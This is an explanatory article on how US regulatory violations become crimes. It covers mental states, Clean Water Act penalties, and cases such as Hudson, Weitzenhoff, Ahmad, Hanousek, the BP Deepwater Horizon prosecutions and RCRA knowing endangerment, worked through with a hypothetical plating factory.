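# When Regulatory Violations Become Crimes: Knowing Breach, Endangerment, Fraud and the Liability of AI Companies

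## What separates a civil violation from a crime?

Companies often break the permit conditions, technical standards and reporting duties that governments impose on them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the main federal environmental regulator in the United States, oversees some 40 million public and private entities. One limited assessment put noncompliance in certain programmes as high as 34% to 61%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026), a guide for members of Congress. Most breaches that officials pursue end as civil violations, in which the company pays a money penalty or obeys an order to comply, and nobody gets a criminal record. A few are prosecuted as crimes, usually depending on what the violator knew, whether the breach endangered other people and whether anyone lied about what happened. American courts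 developed much of this law in cases about pollution, food, drugs and banking. It also applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), although *Artificial Guilt*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers, calls it uncertain how prosecutors and courts will respond to harms from AI.

A hypothetical factory illustrates the difference between a civil violation and a crime. It plates metal parts and has a permit to discharge treated wastewater into a river. The permit limits the zinc in that water and requires the factory to take samples every quarter and report the results. In January a filter fails and the zinc rises to twice the limit, but nobody notices. In late March the laboratory sends the quarter's results to the plant manager, who sees the excess, estimates that replacing the filter would mean losing a week's production, and keeps the plant running. When the report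 is due at the end of April, the manager enters a false figure just under the limit.

The river receives the same zinc in February as in April, but the factory's legal position changes a great deal between the two months.

### The ladder of mental states

A crime normally has two parts, a prohibited act and a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea* or the mental state. Mental states are ranked, and a prosecutor generally has more to prove for each higher one.

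| Mental state | Meaning | At the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The act is enough, whatever the person knew and however careful the person was | The filter fails without warning |
| Negligence | Failure to take the care a reasonable person would take | The manufacturer recommends monthly checks, and nobody has made one for two years |
| Recklessness | Awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk, and disregard of it | An engineer warns the manager that the filter is about to fail, and the manager does nothing |
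| Knowledge | Awareness of the facts that make the conduct a violation | The manager reads the laboratory's results and keeps discharging |
| Willfulness | Knowledge that the conduct is unlawful | The manager also understands that the discharge breaks the law |

According to EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement*, civil liability in environmental law arises from the mere existence of a violation, so the factory can owe a penalty for January and February even though nobody there did anything blameworthy. A prosecutor would have little basis for a criminal case over those months. David Uhlmann, who once ran the Justice Department's Environmental Crimes Section, considers almost the same facts in *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime* (2014). He concludes that a mechanical failure that pushes a plant over its limit is not a knowing violation and would probably bring only civil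 or administrative enforcement, unless the company fails to report the excess promptly and accurately.

Negligence is rarely enough for a criminal charge, but it is under the Clean Water Act, the federal law behind the factory's permit. A first negligent offence carries up to one year in prison. Courts have generally read "negligently" in its ordinary sense, as failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take. Two years of missed filter checks could therefore make the January accident a misdemeanour. Under a few statutes, prosecutors can obtain misdemeanour convictions without proving any mental state. Uhlmann names the Refuse Act and the Migratory Bird Treaty Act.

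Recklessness matters most when someone gets hurt. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded the danger to save money. The jury acquitted the company, and Just Security takes the verdict as a sign that criminal recklessness is hard to prove.

Environmental statutes require knowledge more often than any other mental state. A person acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts, as the manager is after reading the laboratory's results in March. Ignorance of the law is usually no excuse, though courts have disagreed about how much of the legal background counts among "the facts". Telling the laboratory to stop sending results would not protect the manager, because courts generally treat someone as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably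 true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts call this willful blindness. They also attribute to a company what its employees know in the course of their jobs, which allows a corporation to be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge.

To prove willfulness, the prosecutor must usually also show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not which provision it broke. The Supreme Court has required knowledge of the specific legal duty only for certain highly technical laws, such as some criminal tax laws. The false figure in the April report would be strong evidence of willfulness, because a manager who believed the discharge was lawful would have had little reason to disguise it.

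### Who brings the case, and what a conviction adds

Three sets of officials could act against the factory. The EPA can order it to comply, or impose a penalty after offering a hearing, without going to court. These administrative actions are by far the most common, and the agency starts more than ten of them for every new civil lawsuit. Civil lawyers at the Department of Justice can sue in federal court on the EPA's behalf, and many pollution statutes also let private citizens sue. Only government prosecutors can bring a criminal case, and for a federal felony they normally need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether there is probable cause to charge.

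The standard of proof also differs. In an administrative hearing or a civil suit, the government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its account is more likely true than not, which the EPA describes as anything above 50%. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt, including the defendant's mental state. If the laboratory's email reached the manager's inbox in March but no record shows that anyone opened it, the missing record makes no difference to a civil penalty for the discharge, but it could decide whether a charge of knowing violation succeeds.

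A civil defendant can also settle without admitting a violation, which a defendant who pleads guilty to a crime cannot do.

Prison is the clearest difference between a civil violation and a crime. Maximum sentences for federal environmental crimes range from 30 days to 20 years, and they apply to individuals such as the plant manager. A court cannot imprison a company, but it can put the company on probation under a compliance plan or an outside monitor. It can also order restitution to victims if prosecutors have also charged an offence under the general criminal code. Financial penalties distinguish the two systems less clearly. Before adjustments for inflation, the statutory text in EPA's *Clean Water Act Section 309* caps both the civil penalty and the fine for a first negligent crime at $25,000 a day.

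A company can lose government customers if it is convicted of a crime. After a criminal conviction under the Clean Water Act, federal agencies may not contract for work at the facility where the violation occurred until the EPA certifies that the company has corrected the problem. But agencies can also debar contractors, or exclude them from government work, through civil procedures, so exclusion is not purely a criminal sanction.

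### How a rule acquires a criminal penalty

Breaking an agency's rule is a crime only if Congress has passed a statute that makes it one. For the factory, Congress made it an offence to violate "any permit condition or limitation" negligently or knowingly, and a state or federal official then wrote a zinc limit into the permit. Such a violation of the zinc limit can therefore lead to prison, even though Congress never saw the number. Uhlmann observes that failing to keep documents for the required period can satisfy the act requirement, just as excess pollution can.

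Nobody has a reliable count of the federal regulations that carry criminal penalties. The White House's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands of crimes in federal regulations. In it, President Trump criticizes letting the executive branch write law as well as enforce it, and tells agencies to list every regulation that carries a criminal penalty, with the mental state for each. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) lists 62, but it covers only the department's own regulations, mainly on drugs, firearms and explosives. Congress directly defined most of the crimes the department prosecutes. Liskow's *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a much broader EPA list, with offences under at least eleven statutes. In each case, breaking the regulation is a crime only if the violator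 had the mental state that Congress set.

A single rule can carry both civil and criminal penalties. Under the Clean Water Act, the factory that exceeds its zinc limit can face a compliance order, an administrative penalty, a civil suit and a prosecution, and officials may use more than one of them for the same discharge. This seems to conflict with the Constitution's Double Jeopardy Clause, which protects people from being tried or punished twice for the same offence. The Supreme Court addressed the problem in a case about two small banks in Oklahoma.

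John Hudson chaired two banks. The federal regulator of national banks concluded that he and two colleagues had arranged loans to third parties that were really for Hudson's benefit. In 1989 the three settled, paying between $12,500 and $16,500 each and agreeing to stay out of banking unless regulators gave written permission. In 1992 a grand jury indicted them over the same loans. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the prosecution could go ahead.

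The majority held that the clause forbids only a second *criminal* punishment. To classify a penalty, a court first asks whether the legislature meant it to be civil. If so, only "the clearest proof" that the penalty is punitive in purpose or effect can make it criminal. The bankers had no such proof. Congress had called the money penalties civil and had left the industry ban to regulatory agencies, and officials could impose either sanction without finding a guilty mind. The lack of a mental-state requirement makes civil penalties easy to impose, and it also helps keep them civil in the constitutional sense.

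The majority in *Hudson* largely disavowed *United States v. Halper* (1989), in which the Court had treated a civil penalty as a second punishment because it was so far out of proportion to the loss. Irwin Halper had overcharged the Medicare programme by less than $600, gone to prison for it, and then faced a civil penalty of $130,000. The majority called the *Halper* test unworkable, since every civil penalty deters to some degree. Justice Stevens thought the discussion unnecessary because the bankers' civil violations and their alleged crimes had different elements, and so were different offences anyway. Extreme penalties remain open to challenge, especially under the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. After *Hudson*, if the EPA penalises the factory in May, prosecutors can still charge the company and its manager the following year.

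### Two routes to a conviction

Critics have long said that this structure does too little to separate mistakes from crimes. In *Environmental Crimes* (1991), Locke, a former federal prosecutor who had moved into private practice, argued that almost any environmental violation, however accidental, could become a criminal case. Uhlmann accepts much of this complaint. He argues that an accident does rule out a felony charge that requires knowledge, but that most pollution is deliberate in the sense that someone knows it is happening. Managers of a plant without a required pollution control device almost certainly know that the device is missing, yet the government typically pursues such cases with civil or administrative remedies.

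On this evidence, a conviction usually requires a guilty mind, but whether a knowing violator is prosecuted or pays a civil penalty also depends heavily on prosecutors' choices.

Contracts work differently, because legislatures have not attached a general criminal penalty to breaking them. If the factory promises a carmaker 10,000 parts by June and delivers them in August, the carmaker can sue for its losses, but prosecutors have no case, even if the managers chose to be late because another customer paid more. If the managers took the carmaker's deposit with no intention of making the parts, however, they could be prosecuted for fraud.

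A regulatory breach can therefore lead to a conviction in two ways. The violation may itself be an offence if someone commits it with the required mental state, as when the manager reads the March results and keeps discharging. Another crime may also accompany the violation. The manager might know that the discharge puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, which raises the maximum sentence to 15 years. At the factory, deception is more likely. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution* lists knowingly false statements and tampering with monitoring equipment as separate crimes, each punishable by up to two years in prison for a first offence.

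The general criminal code also covers the same conduct, with heavier penalties. The Congressional Research Service notes that one falsified discharge report can violate the federal false-statement law and several laws against obstruction of justice. If the laboratory technician agreed to help with the false figure, both could also face a conspiracy charge, and prosecutors would not have to prove that they completed the planned crime. Even if the January failure was an unavoidable accident, a knowingly false report about it could be a felony.

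## How much must a company have known?

The Clean Water Act, the law behind the plating factory's permit, bases criminal punishment on the violator's state of mind. Under 33 U.S.C. 1319, any violation can bring a civil penalty, a first negligent violation is a misdemeanour and a knowing violation is a felony. *Hanousek v. United States*, a 1999 government brief to the Supreme Court by Waxman, Schiffer and Durkee, lays out the criminal penalties, which Congress has not changed since. Agencies must adjust civil penalties for inflation, so the civil maximum has risen above the $25,000 in the statute's text. In July 2026 it was $68,445 a day for each violation, according to *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations.

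Suppose the factory releases too much zinc for ten days, and each day counts as one violation.

| Case | What the government must prove | Per day | Ten days | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil suit | The violation | Up to $68,445 | Up to $684,450 | None |
| Negligent crime, first conviction | Failure to take ordinary care | $2,500 to $25,000 | $25,000 to $250,000 | 1 year |
| Negligent crime, later conviction | The same | Up to $50,000 | Up to $500,000 | 2 years |
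| Knowing crime, first conviction | Awareness of the facts | $5,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | 3 years |
| Knowing crime, later conviction | The same | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | 6 years |

If the filter failed without warning, only the civil row applies. If the company had missed checks for two years, the negligence rows apply. If the manager read the laboratory's results and kept running the plant for ten more days, the knowing rows apply.

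By these figures, a company that did nothing blameworthy can owe more ($684,450) than a first-time felon ($500,000). This is because the inflation adjustments do not apply to the daily criminal fines, which Congress fixed in 1987. However, a general federal statute lets judges go beyond those fines, up to twice what the offender gained or the victims lost. The manager kept the plant running to avoid losing a week's production. If that week was worth $600,000 in profit, the company could be fined $1.2 million.

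A civil penalty depends on the number of days of violation as much as on the daily rate. Many permits limit the monthly average as well as the amount on any one day. In 1986 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and its neighbours, held that exceeding a monthly average counts as a violation on every day of that month. If ten days of high discharges push a 30-day average over the limit, the penalty could therefore be as much as $2,053,350. Without going to court, the EPA can impose at most $27,378 a day and $342,218 in total, so at the maximum daily rate the penalty reaches its limit on the thirteenth day. These figures are all maximums, and a judge setting a civil penalty also weighs the seriousness of the violation, the money the company saved, its record and its efforts to comply.

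### What a knowing violator knows

The factory manager might know only that water is leaving the plant, or might also know that the water carries a lot of zinc, or that the permit forbids that much. Courts have disagreed about how many of these facts a prosecutor has to prove to show that the manager acted "knowingly."

In 1971 the Supreme Court interpreted a law that made it a crime to "knowingly violate" certain federal shipping regulations. The International Minerals & Chemical Corporation had shipped two strong acids without writing "corrosive liquid" on the shipping papers, as one of those regulations required. A trial judge dismissed the charge because prosecutors had not alleged that the company knew about the regulation, but the Supreme Court reinstated it by six votes to three. The majority held that a shipper must know it is shipping a dangerous acid, but need not know that a rule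 governs the paperwork. When goods are that dangerous, "the probability of regulation is so great" that courts presume anyone who handles them is aware of it. The majority added that a shipper who honestly believed the container held distilled water would not be guilty.

The presumption comes from the doctrine of public welfare offences. These are crimes that protect health or safety, and courts require little or no proof of a guilty mind for them. Courts normally assume that Congress meant to require a guilty mind even where a statute does not mention one, but they began to relax that assumption for dangerous goods in the early twentieth century. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), a case about selling narcotics without the required tax form, the Supreme Court reasoned that sellers of poison or diseased food can endanger people through negligence alone, so to encourage care, the law may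 punish sellers for their ignorance.

Two later decisions showed the limits of the doctrine. Frank Liparota, part-owner of a Chicago sandwich shop, bought food stamps from an undercover agent for less than their face value. The statute punished anyone who knowingly acquired the stamps in a way the law did not authorise. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove Liparota knew his purchase was unauthorised. Food stamps are not dangerous, and a looser reading would have criminalised people who spent their stamps at a shop that, unknown to them, was breaking the programme's rules.

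In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found that Harold Staples had a rifle altered to fire automatically, which he had not registered as a machine gun. He faced up to ten years in prison and testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he owned it. The Court held that the government had to prove Staples knew the rifle could fire automatically. It reasoned that although guns are dangerous, millions of Americans own them lawfully, so having one does not warn the owner to expect strict regulation. The Court also considered the severity of the sentence, since public welfare offences had traditionally carried light penalties.

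Water pollution is not clearly like either the acid case or the rifle case. In the 1990s, two federal appeals courts decided water pollution cases that lawyers still cite against each other.

Michael Weitzenhoff and Thomas Mariani managed a sewage treatment plant in Honolulu. According to CaseBriefsCo's *United States v. Weitzenhoff*, a summary for law students, they had employees pump surplus sludge into the pipe that emptied into the ocean on more than 40 occasions, bypassing the plant's sampling equipment. About 436,000 pounds of solids reached the sea. The managers said they had believed their permit allowed it. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld their felony convictions. It classed the Clean Water Act's crimes as public welfare offences and held that the government had to prove the managers knew they were discharging sludge, but not that they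 knew this broke the permit or the law.

Attique Ahmad owned a convenience store and petrol station in Conroe, Texas, where an underground tank was leaking and letting in water. According to Feldman's *United States v. Ahmad*, a testing company told him the tank had to be empty before it could be repaired, so he rented a pump and emptied it. Thousands of gallons of gasoline ran into a storm drain and the city's sewers, creating what fire officials described as a "tremendous explosion hazard" that could have killed hundreds of people. When investigators traced the fuel to a manhole outside the store, Ahmad denied having run a pump the night before, then admitted using one but denied emptying the tank, according to the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. At trial, he argued that he had thought the pump was removing water. The Fifth Circuit reversed his convictions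 in 1996 because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without deciding whether he knew the liquid was gasoline.

*Polluter Pleads Ignorance And Wins* (Shanoff, 1997) reported that the reversal angered the Justice Department and environmentalists. Yet Ahmad's defence was close to the distilled-water example in the *International Minerals* opinion, and the Fifth Circuit did not declare him innocent. Prosecutors could still retry him and argue that he would not have emptied the fuel tank at night, and then lied about it, if he had believed it held water.

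The two decisions conflict less than is often thought, because they concern different mistakes. The Honolulu managers knew what was in the pipe but said they had misunderstood the permit, while Ahmad said he had been mistaken about what was in the tank. The Fourth Circuit combined the two positions in 1997, in the prosecution of a Maryland developer accused of filling wetlands. Judge Niemeyer wrote that the government must prove the defendant knew the facts behind each element of the offence, but not that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. It remains disputed whether misreading a permit is a mistake of fact or of law. If the factory's manager knows how much zinc is in the water but honestly believes that the permit allows twice as much as it does, the manager is guilty of a felony under the Ninth Circuit's rule. The manager could use the reasoning in Ahmad's case to argue that a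 permit's limit is a fact, but the Fifth Circuit did not have to decide that point.

Critics have attacked the Ninth Circuit's rule on this ground. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, dissenting with several colleagues when the full court declined to rehear the case, argued that Congress had made it a crime to knowingly violate a permit, and that someone who thinks the permit allows the discharge is not doing so. Carmichael, in a student article for the *Indiana Law Journal*, called the result strict criminal liability. That is an overstatement, because the government still had to prove that the managers knew they were discharging sludge. The plant's sampling equipment also gave the jury good reason to doubt that the mistake was honest. But the court did not require proof of dishonesty, so the rule would also cover a manager who had hidden nothing.

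Recent Supreme Court decisions lean towards the critics' view. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019) the Court held that prosecutors who charge a foreigner with having a gun while unlawfully in the country must prove he knew his status was unlawful. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022) it held that convicting doctors of unlawfully prescribing opioids requires proof that they knew or intended that their prescriptions were unauthorised. Neither case concerned pollution, and *International Minerals* is still good law.

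### Choosing not to find out

When liability depends on knowledge, managers have a reason to avoid learning about violations, so courts treat willful blindness as a form of knowledge. The Supreme Court explained the doctrine most fully in a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, then asked an American lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning that it was a copy. The lawyer found no infringement. The Court treated the manufacturer as knowing about the patent, and confirmed that a willfully blind defendant must strongly suspect a fact and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

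These two conditions distinguish willful blindness from carelessness. A factory manager who never thinks about the filter is negligent at most. A manager who notices that the filter's pressure gauge has dropped to zero, guesses why and cancels the next sample meets both conditions, so a jury can treat the manager as having known about the zinc.

A Fifth Circuit panel warned that when jurors are instructed on deliberate ignorance, they "might convict for negligence or stupidity", so trial judges should give the instruction only when the defendant denies guilty knowledge and the evidence points to deliberate avoidance. In a drug case reviewed by the same court, the trial judge told jurors that carelessness or foolishness was not enough, and that they must acquit if they found that the defendant actually believed the deal did not involve marijuana. In a case like Ahmad, such an instruction would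 protect a store owner who truly believed the tank held water, but not one who smelled gasoline at the pump and deliberately avoided checking.

Eight justices in *Global-Tech* let willful blindness substitute for knowledge, noting that every federal appeals court but one had already accepted the doctrine in criminal cases. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge and that courts should not treat it as knowledge when Congress has required knowledge.

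The doctrine applies to someone who suspects a particular fact and avoids confirming it. But if a company has never set up the tests that would raise the suspicion, in most cases its ignorance can support a charge of negligence, though not one that requires knowledge.

### How a warning changes the next violation

Prosecutors rarely have a confession about what a manager knew. More often they have documents, and a violation that looked accidental in January can look deliberate by June because of documents that arrived in between.

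Suppose that on 3 May an inspector at the factory finds a leaking valve that lets untreated water past the filter, and gives the manager a report. Any zinc discharged through the valve in April was probably an accident. If the leak continues on 4 May, the manager knows about the discharge, and each further day adds another count. A memo from an engineer would have the same effect as the inspector's report. If the engineer had emailed the manager about the valve on 20 April, the manager would have known from that date, and the inspector's visit would hardly matter.

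A warning letter can also give a company knowledge of the law. Under section 1319, U.S. Code's *Enforcement* allows the EPA to notify a factory and the state when it finds the factory breaking a state-issued permit. If the state has not taken action after 30 days, the EPA must issue an order or sue. The letter identifies both the permit condition and the discharge, so the manager can no longer claim to have misread the limit. In the western states, where a misreading is no defence anyway, the letter still helps persuade a jury that the manager did not make an honest mistake.

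A warning shows knowledge only of the problem it describes. If the factory repairs the valve and a new filter then fails unnoticed in August, the May report does not make the August discharge a knowing one. It does make negligence easier to prove, because a reasonable manager would check more often after one failure. The warning also has to reach somebody, and a reply reading "noted, keep running" is much stronger evidence of what an individual knew than an unopened email.

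This gives managers a reason to keep bad news out of writing. The doctrine of willful blindness partly counters that incentive, since an order not to put concerns in email is evidence of what the person giving it suspected. Managers also have a reason to keep records, because a memo that documents a fault and the repair that followed is good evidence that the company took reasonable care.

### When Congress requires willfulness

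Knowledge of the facts works well as a test when anyone who knows them can guess that some rule applies, as with piping sludge into the sea or shipping acid. For rules about conduct that looks harmless, Congress sometimes requires proof that the defendant acted "willfully".

The Supreme Court applied the stricter test to a gambler, Waldemar Ratzlaf. He owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino explained that it had to report cash payments above $10,000, Ratzlaf avoided the report by going from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for slightly less than that. Splitting up payments for this purpose was itself a crime, but the trial judge told jurors that Ratzlaf did not need to know that. In 1994 five justices reversed the conviction, reasoning that people can have innocent motives for keeping their cash private. Later that year Congress removed the willfulness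 requirement from the offence, so prosecutors no longer had to prove that a defendant knew splitting up payments was illegal.

Tax law requires even more knowledge for a conviction. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), about an airline pilot who stopped filing returns, the Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of the tax code is a defence even if it is unreasonable, though disagreeing with the code is not. Outside tax and a few similar areas, prosecutors have to prove less. Sillasse Bryan sold handguns on Brooklyn street corners without a federal licence, used other people to buy them and promised customers that the serial numbers would be filed off. The Court upheld Bryan's conviction in 1998 because this conduct showed that Bryan knew the business was illegal. Prosecutors did not have to show that Bryan knew about the licensing requirement.

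If only willful violations of the factory's permit were crimes, the laboratory's results would no longer be enough to convict the manager. The prosecutor would also look for records of training on the permit, earlier citations, a compliance officer's objections, or an attempt to hide the discharge, such as the false figure in the April report.

A willfulness requirement would also give the manager a defence. Someone who gives a lawyer all the facts, is told the conduct is legal and follows that advice in good faith is not acting willfully, even if the lawyer is wrong. The advice does little to help a defendant whose crime requires only knowledge of the facts. The difference matters to large companies, which take legal advice on most difficult decisions, and in fields such as export controls, where Congress has made only willful violations criminal.

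### When carelessness is enough

On the evening of 1 October 1994, Edward Hanousek was at home and had no reason to think he was committing a crime. He was roadmaster of the White Pass & Yukon Railroad, which runs from Skagway, Alaska, to Whitehorse, Canada. His work included supervising a project to blast rock beside the track, on an embankment 200 feet above the Skagway River. A high-pressure oil pipeline ran within a few feet of the rails.

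Before Hanousek took over the project in May, a contractor had covered about 300 feet of the pipeline with railway ties, sand and gravel, the customary protection. As work moved along the 1,000-foot site, nobody covered any more of the pipe. The only added protection was a movable platform under the backhoe that loaded rock over the pipe. One evening in October, the contractor's operator drove the backhoe 50 to 100 yards from the platform to sweep fallen rocks off the track, and hit the pipe where it lay under a few inches of soil. Between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of heating oil reached the river over the following days.

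A jury convicted Hanousek of negligently discharging oil and acquitted him of conspiring to mislead the Coast Guard. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison, six months in a halfway house and six months of supervised release, and fined him $5,000.

Hanousek argued on appeal that a criminal conviction should require a gross departure from reasonable care. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in Judge Thompson's opinion in *United States of America v. Edward Hanousek, Jr* (1999), because Congress had written only "negligently" here but "gross negligence" elsewhere in the same statute. The court also found no violation of due process. It relied on the public welfare doctrine, reasoning that Hanousek knew about the pipeline and did not claim to be unaware of what would happen if heavy machinery broke it. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict Hanousek only for his own negligence,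 not for the operator's. Tom Stagg, a visiting judge on the panel, planned to dissent, but no dissent appeared.

When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2000, Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. Drawing on his own opinion in *Staples*, he argued that the Clean Water Act does not belong in the public welfare category. He reasoned that the doctrine is for dangerous things that put their owners on notice, whereas the Act also covers people who use standard equipment in ordinary industrial work. Nearly everyone in industry knows that regulations apply to them and that an accident could hurt somebody, so he thought the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would extend a narrow exception to almost any industrial crime. He also considered the penalties too heavy for the category, and he warned against exposing "countless numbers of construction workers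 and contractors" to heightened criminal liability.

Thomas's dissent objected more to the "public welfare" label than to Hanousek's conviction, and it left open whether Hanousek's constitutional claim had merit. Waxman and colleagues had already answered part of the objection for the government. They pointed out that the Ninth Circuit took the meaning of "negligently" from the statute's text and used the public welfare doctrine only on the constitutional question. On that question, they argued that the Supreme Court had long accepted strict liability for some dangerous activities, so a negligence standard, under which prosecutors must prove more, must be constitutional too.

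Their brief also defends negligence crimes in general. It argues that negligence is blameworthy because a careful person would have avoided the result, and that it was already one of the four mental states in the Model Penal Code, an influential draft for legislators. Congress chose the standard deliberately in 1972, when Representative William Harsha told the House that the bill would allow criminal charges for "simple negligence". The standard was even lenient compared with the 1899 law on dumping refuse in rivers, which lower courts had read as requiring no fault at all. The brief also cites the Alaska Supreme Court's 1997 decision about Joseph Hazelwood, captain of the *Exxon Valdez* during its oil spill. The court defended ordinary negligence as a standard because it punishes only what society "can reasonably expect to deter".

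Deterrence is the best of these arguments. A civil penalty often falls on the company, and its shareholders are likely to bear the cost, so the penalty may not stop a supervisor from skipping even inexpensive precautions.

Opponents reply that ordinary negligence covers mistakes that most people sometimes make. The defence law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon uses Hanousek's conviction to argue that the clean air and water laws punish conduct not traditionally considered criminal. The facts of the case don't fit that criticism well. Witnesses testified that the normal practice was to shield a pipeline rather than rely on machine operators to avoid it, and Hanousek abandoned that practice for five months while dynamite and heavy equipment were in use nearby. A jury could well have found him reckless if the prosecutor had needed to prove recklessness.

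The criticism has more force against the rule the case established, which would apply equally to a single missed check. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five neighbouring states, went further in 2005. David Ortiz had negligently discharged a pollutant that ended up in the Colorado River, and the trial judge set aside the jury's guilty verdict, reasoning that a person had to know that the drain led to protected water. Judge Lucero (2005) reinstated the verdict, holding that the Act makes a crime of any ordinary negligence that leads to such a discharge, even if the person did not know that the pipe led to a river. Whether that is fair depends on how easily the person could have found out, which is the kind of question a jury has to answer under a negligence standard.

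### One oil spill, two findings

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven workers died, and oil escaped for 87 days. The government brought criminal and civil cases against BP over the blowout, and the company's state of mind mattered in both.

In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 crimes. Eleven were felony counts of neglect by a ship's officers, one for each death. The others were a felony count of obstructing Congress and misdemeanours under the Clean Water Act and the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. The Clean Water Act count was for negligent discharge, the offence of which the Alaskan jury had convicted Hanousek. BP admitted that its two senior supervisors on the rig saw clear signs that the well was not secure during a pressure test a few hours before the explosion, and failed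 to act on them. Only the obstruction charge, which concerned false information BP gave Congress about how fast the oil was flowing, required proof of a deliberate wrong. The company agreed to pay $4 billion, including nearly $1.3 billion in criminal fines. The fines could be that large because a general statute allows a fine of twice the loss. At the Clean Water Act rate of $25,000 a day, the 87-day spill would have cost BP about $2.2 million.

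The civil case then went further than the criminal one on fault. The Clean Water Act has a separate civil penalty for oil spills, which the government can calculate by the barrel at a rate that depends on how badly the defendant behaved. For spills in 2010, the maximum was $1,100 a barrel for an ordinary violation and $4,300 for gross negligence or willful misconduct, according to the eCFR tables. In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier, sitting without a jury in New Orleans, found that BP had been grossly negligent. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to the contractor Halliburton.

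| | Criminal case | Civil case |
|---|---|---|
| Fault over the oil spill | Ordinary negligence, admitted by BP | Gross negligence and willful misconduct, found by a judge |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt, had there been a trial | More likely true than not |
| Outcome | $4 billion, agreed in 2012 | $5.5 billion penalty, settled in 2016 |

Barbier later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels to calculate the penalty. BP's maximum penalty would have been about $3.5 billion at the ordinary rate, but the finding of gross negligence raised it to $13.7 billion. BP settled for a $5.5 billion penalty as part of a wider agreement worth up to $20.8 billion, most of it for damage to natural resources and claims by states and local governments.

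The sums were so large that BP's supporters argued this kind of civil penalty deserves some of the protections of criminal law. The Washington Legal Foundation's *BP Exploration & Production Inc. v. United States* describes the foundation's brief, which asked the Supreme Court to apply the rule of lenity to a dispute over who counts as responsible for a discharge. Under that rule, courts resolve an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Court declined to hear the appeal in June 2015.

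The two supervisors faced the same negligence misdemeanour as individuals, after prosecutors dropped more serious charges over the deaths. Donald Vidrine pleaded guilty and received ten months' probation, a lighter sentence than Hanousek's for a far larger spill. Robert Kaluza went to trial in February 2016, and the jury acquitted him. The jurors had to be sure that he personally had been careless and that his carelessness had caused the spill, whereas the judge in the civil case could consider the whole company's conduct and decide what was more likely than not.

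## When is putting people in danger a crime?

Each of BP's eleven felony counts of neglect depended on a death. Other crimes punish the danger itself, so a manager can be guilty even if no one is hurt. American law has two main offences of this kind. Knowing endangerment is a federal felony in several pollution statutes, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew someone else was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reckless endangerment is a state crime that covers almost any dangerous conduct, and prosecutors must prove only that the defendant knowingly disregarded a serious risk.

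### Knowing endangerment

Congress first created the federal offence in 1980 as part of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), which regulates hazardous waste from the moment a factory produces it until its disposal. Prosecutors originally also had to prove extreme indifference or inexcusable disregard towards human life. According to Environmental Protection's *A stitch in time* (2000), an article in a trade magazine, they obtained no indictments until Congress dropped that requirement in 1984. Under U.S. Code's *Federal enforcement*, the section of RCRA that defines the crime, they must now prove four things:

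1. The defendant knowingly transported, treated, stored, disposed of or exported hazardous waste.
2. In doing so, the defendant committed one of RCRA's ordinary crimes, such as disposing of the waste without a permit.
3. This put another person in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury.
4. The defendant knew about the danger at the time.

An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and a company faces a fine of up to $1 million. Serious bodily injury includes unconsciousness, extreme pain and long-lasting damage to an organ or a mental faculty. A defendant knows about the danger if he "is aware or believes" that his conduct is substantially certain to cause it. For an individual, only personal knowledge counts, although jurors may infer it from circumstances, including any steps the person took to avoid finding out. This limit does not apply to companies,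 so prosecutors can still use the ordinary rule that attributes employees' knowledge to their employer.

Congress added similar felonies to the Clean Water Act in 1987 and the Clean Air Act in 1990, with the same maximum prison term. The Clean Water Act version requires a knowing violation of the Act, such as breaking a permit. The Clean Air Act version covers releases of listed toxic substances into the outdoor air. Prosecutors do not have to prove that such a release broke any other rule, but a release within the limits of a permit or emission standard is not a crime. In the best-known prosecution under that version, a jury in 2009 acquitted W. R. Grace, whose mine had spread asbestos around the town of Libby, Montana, and three of its former executives.

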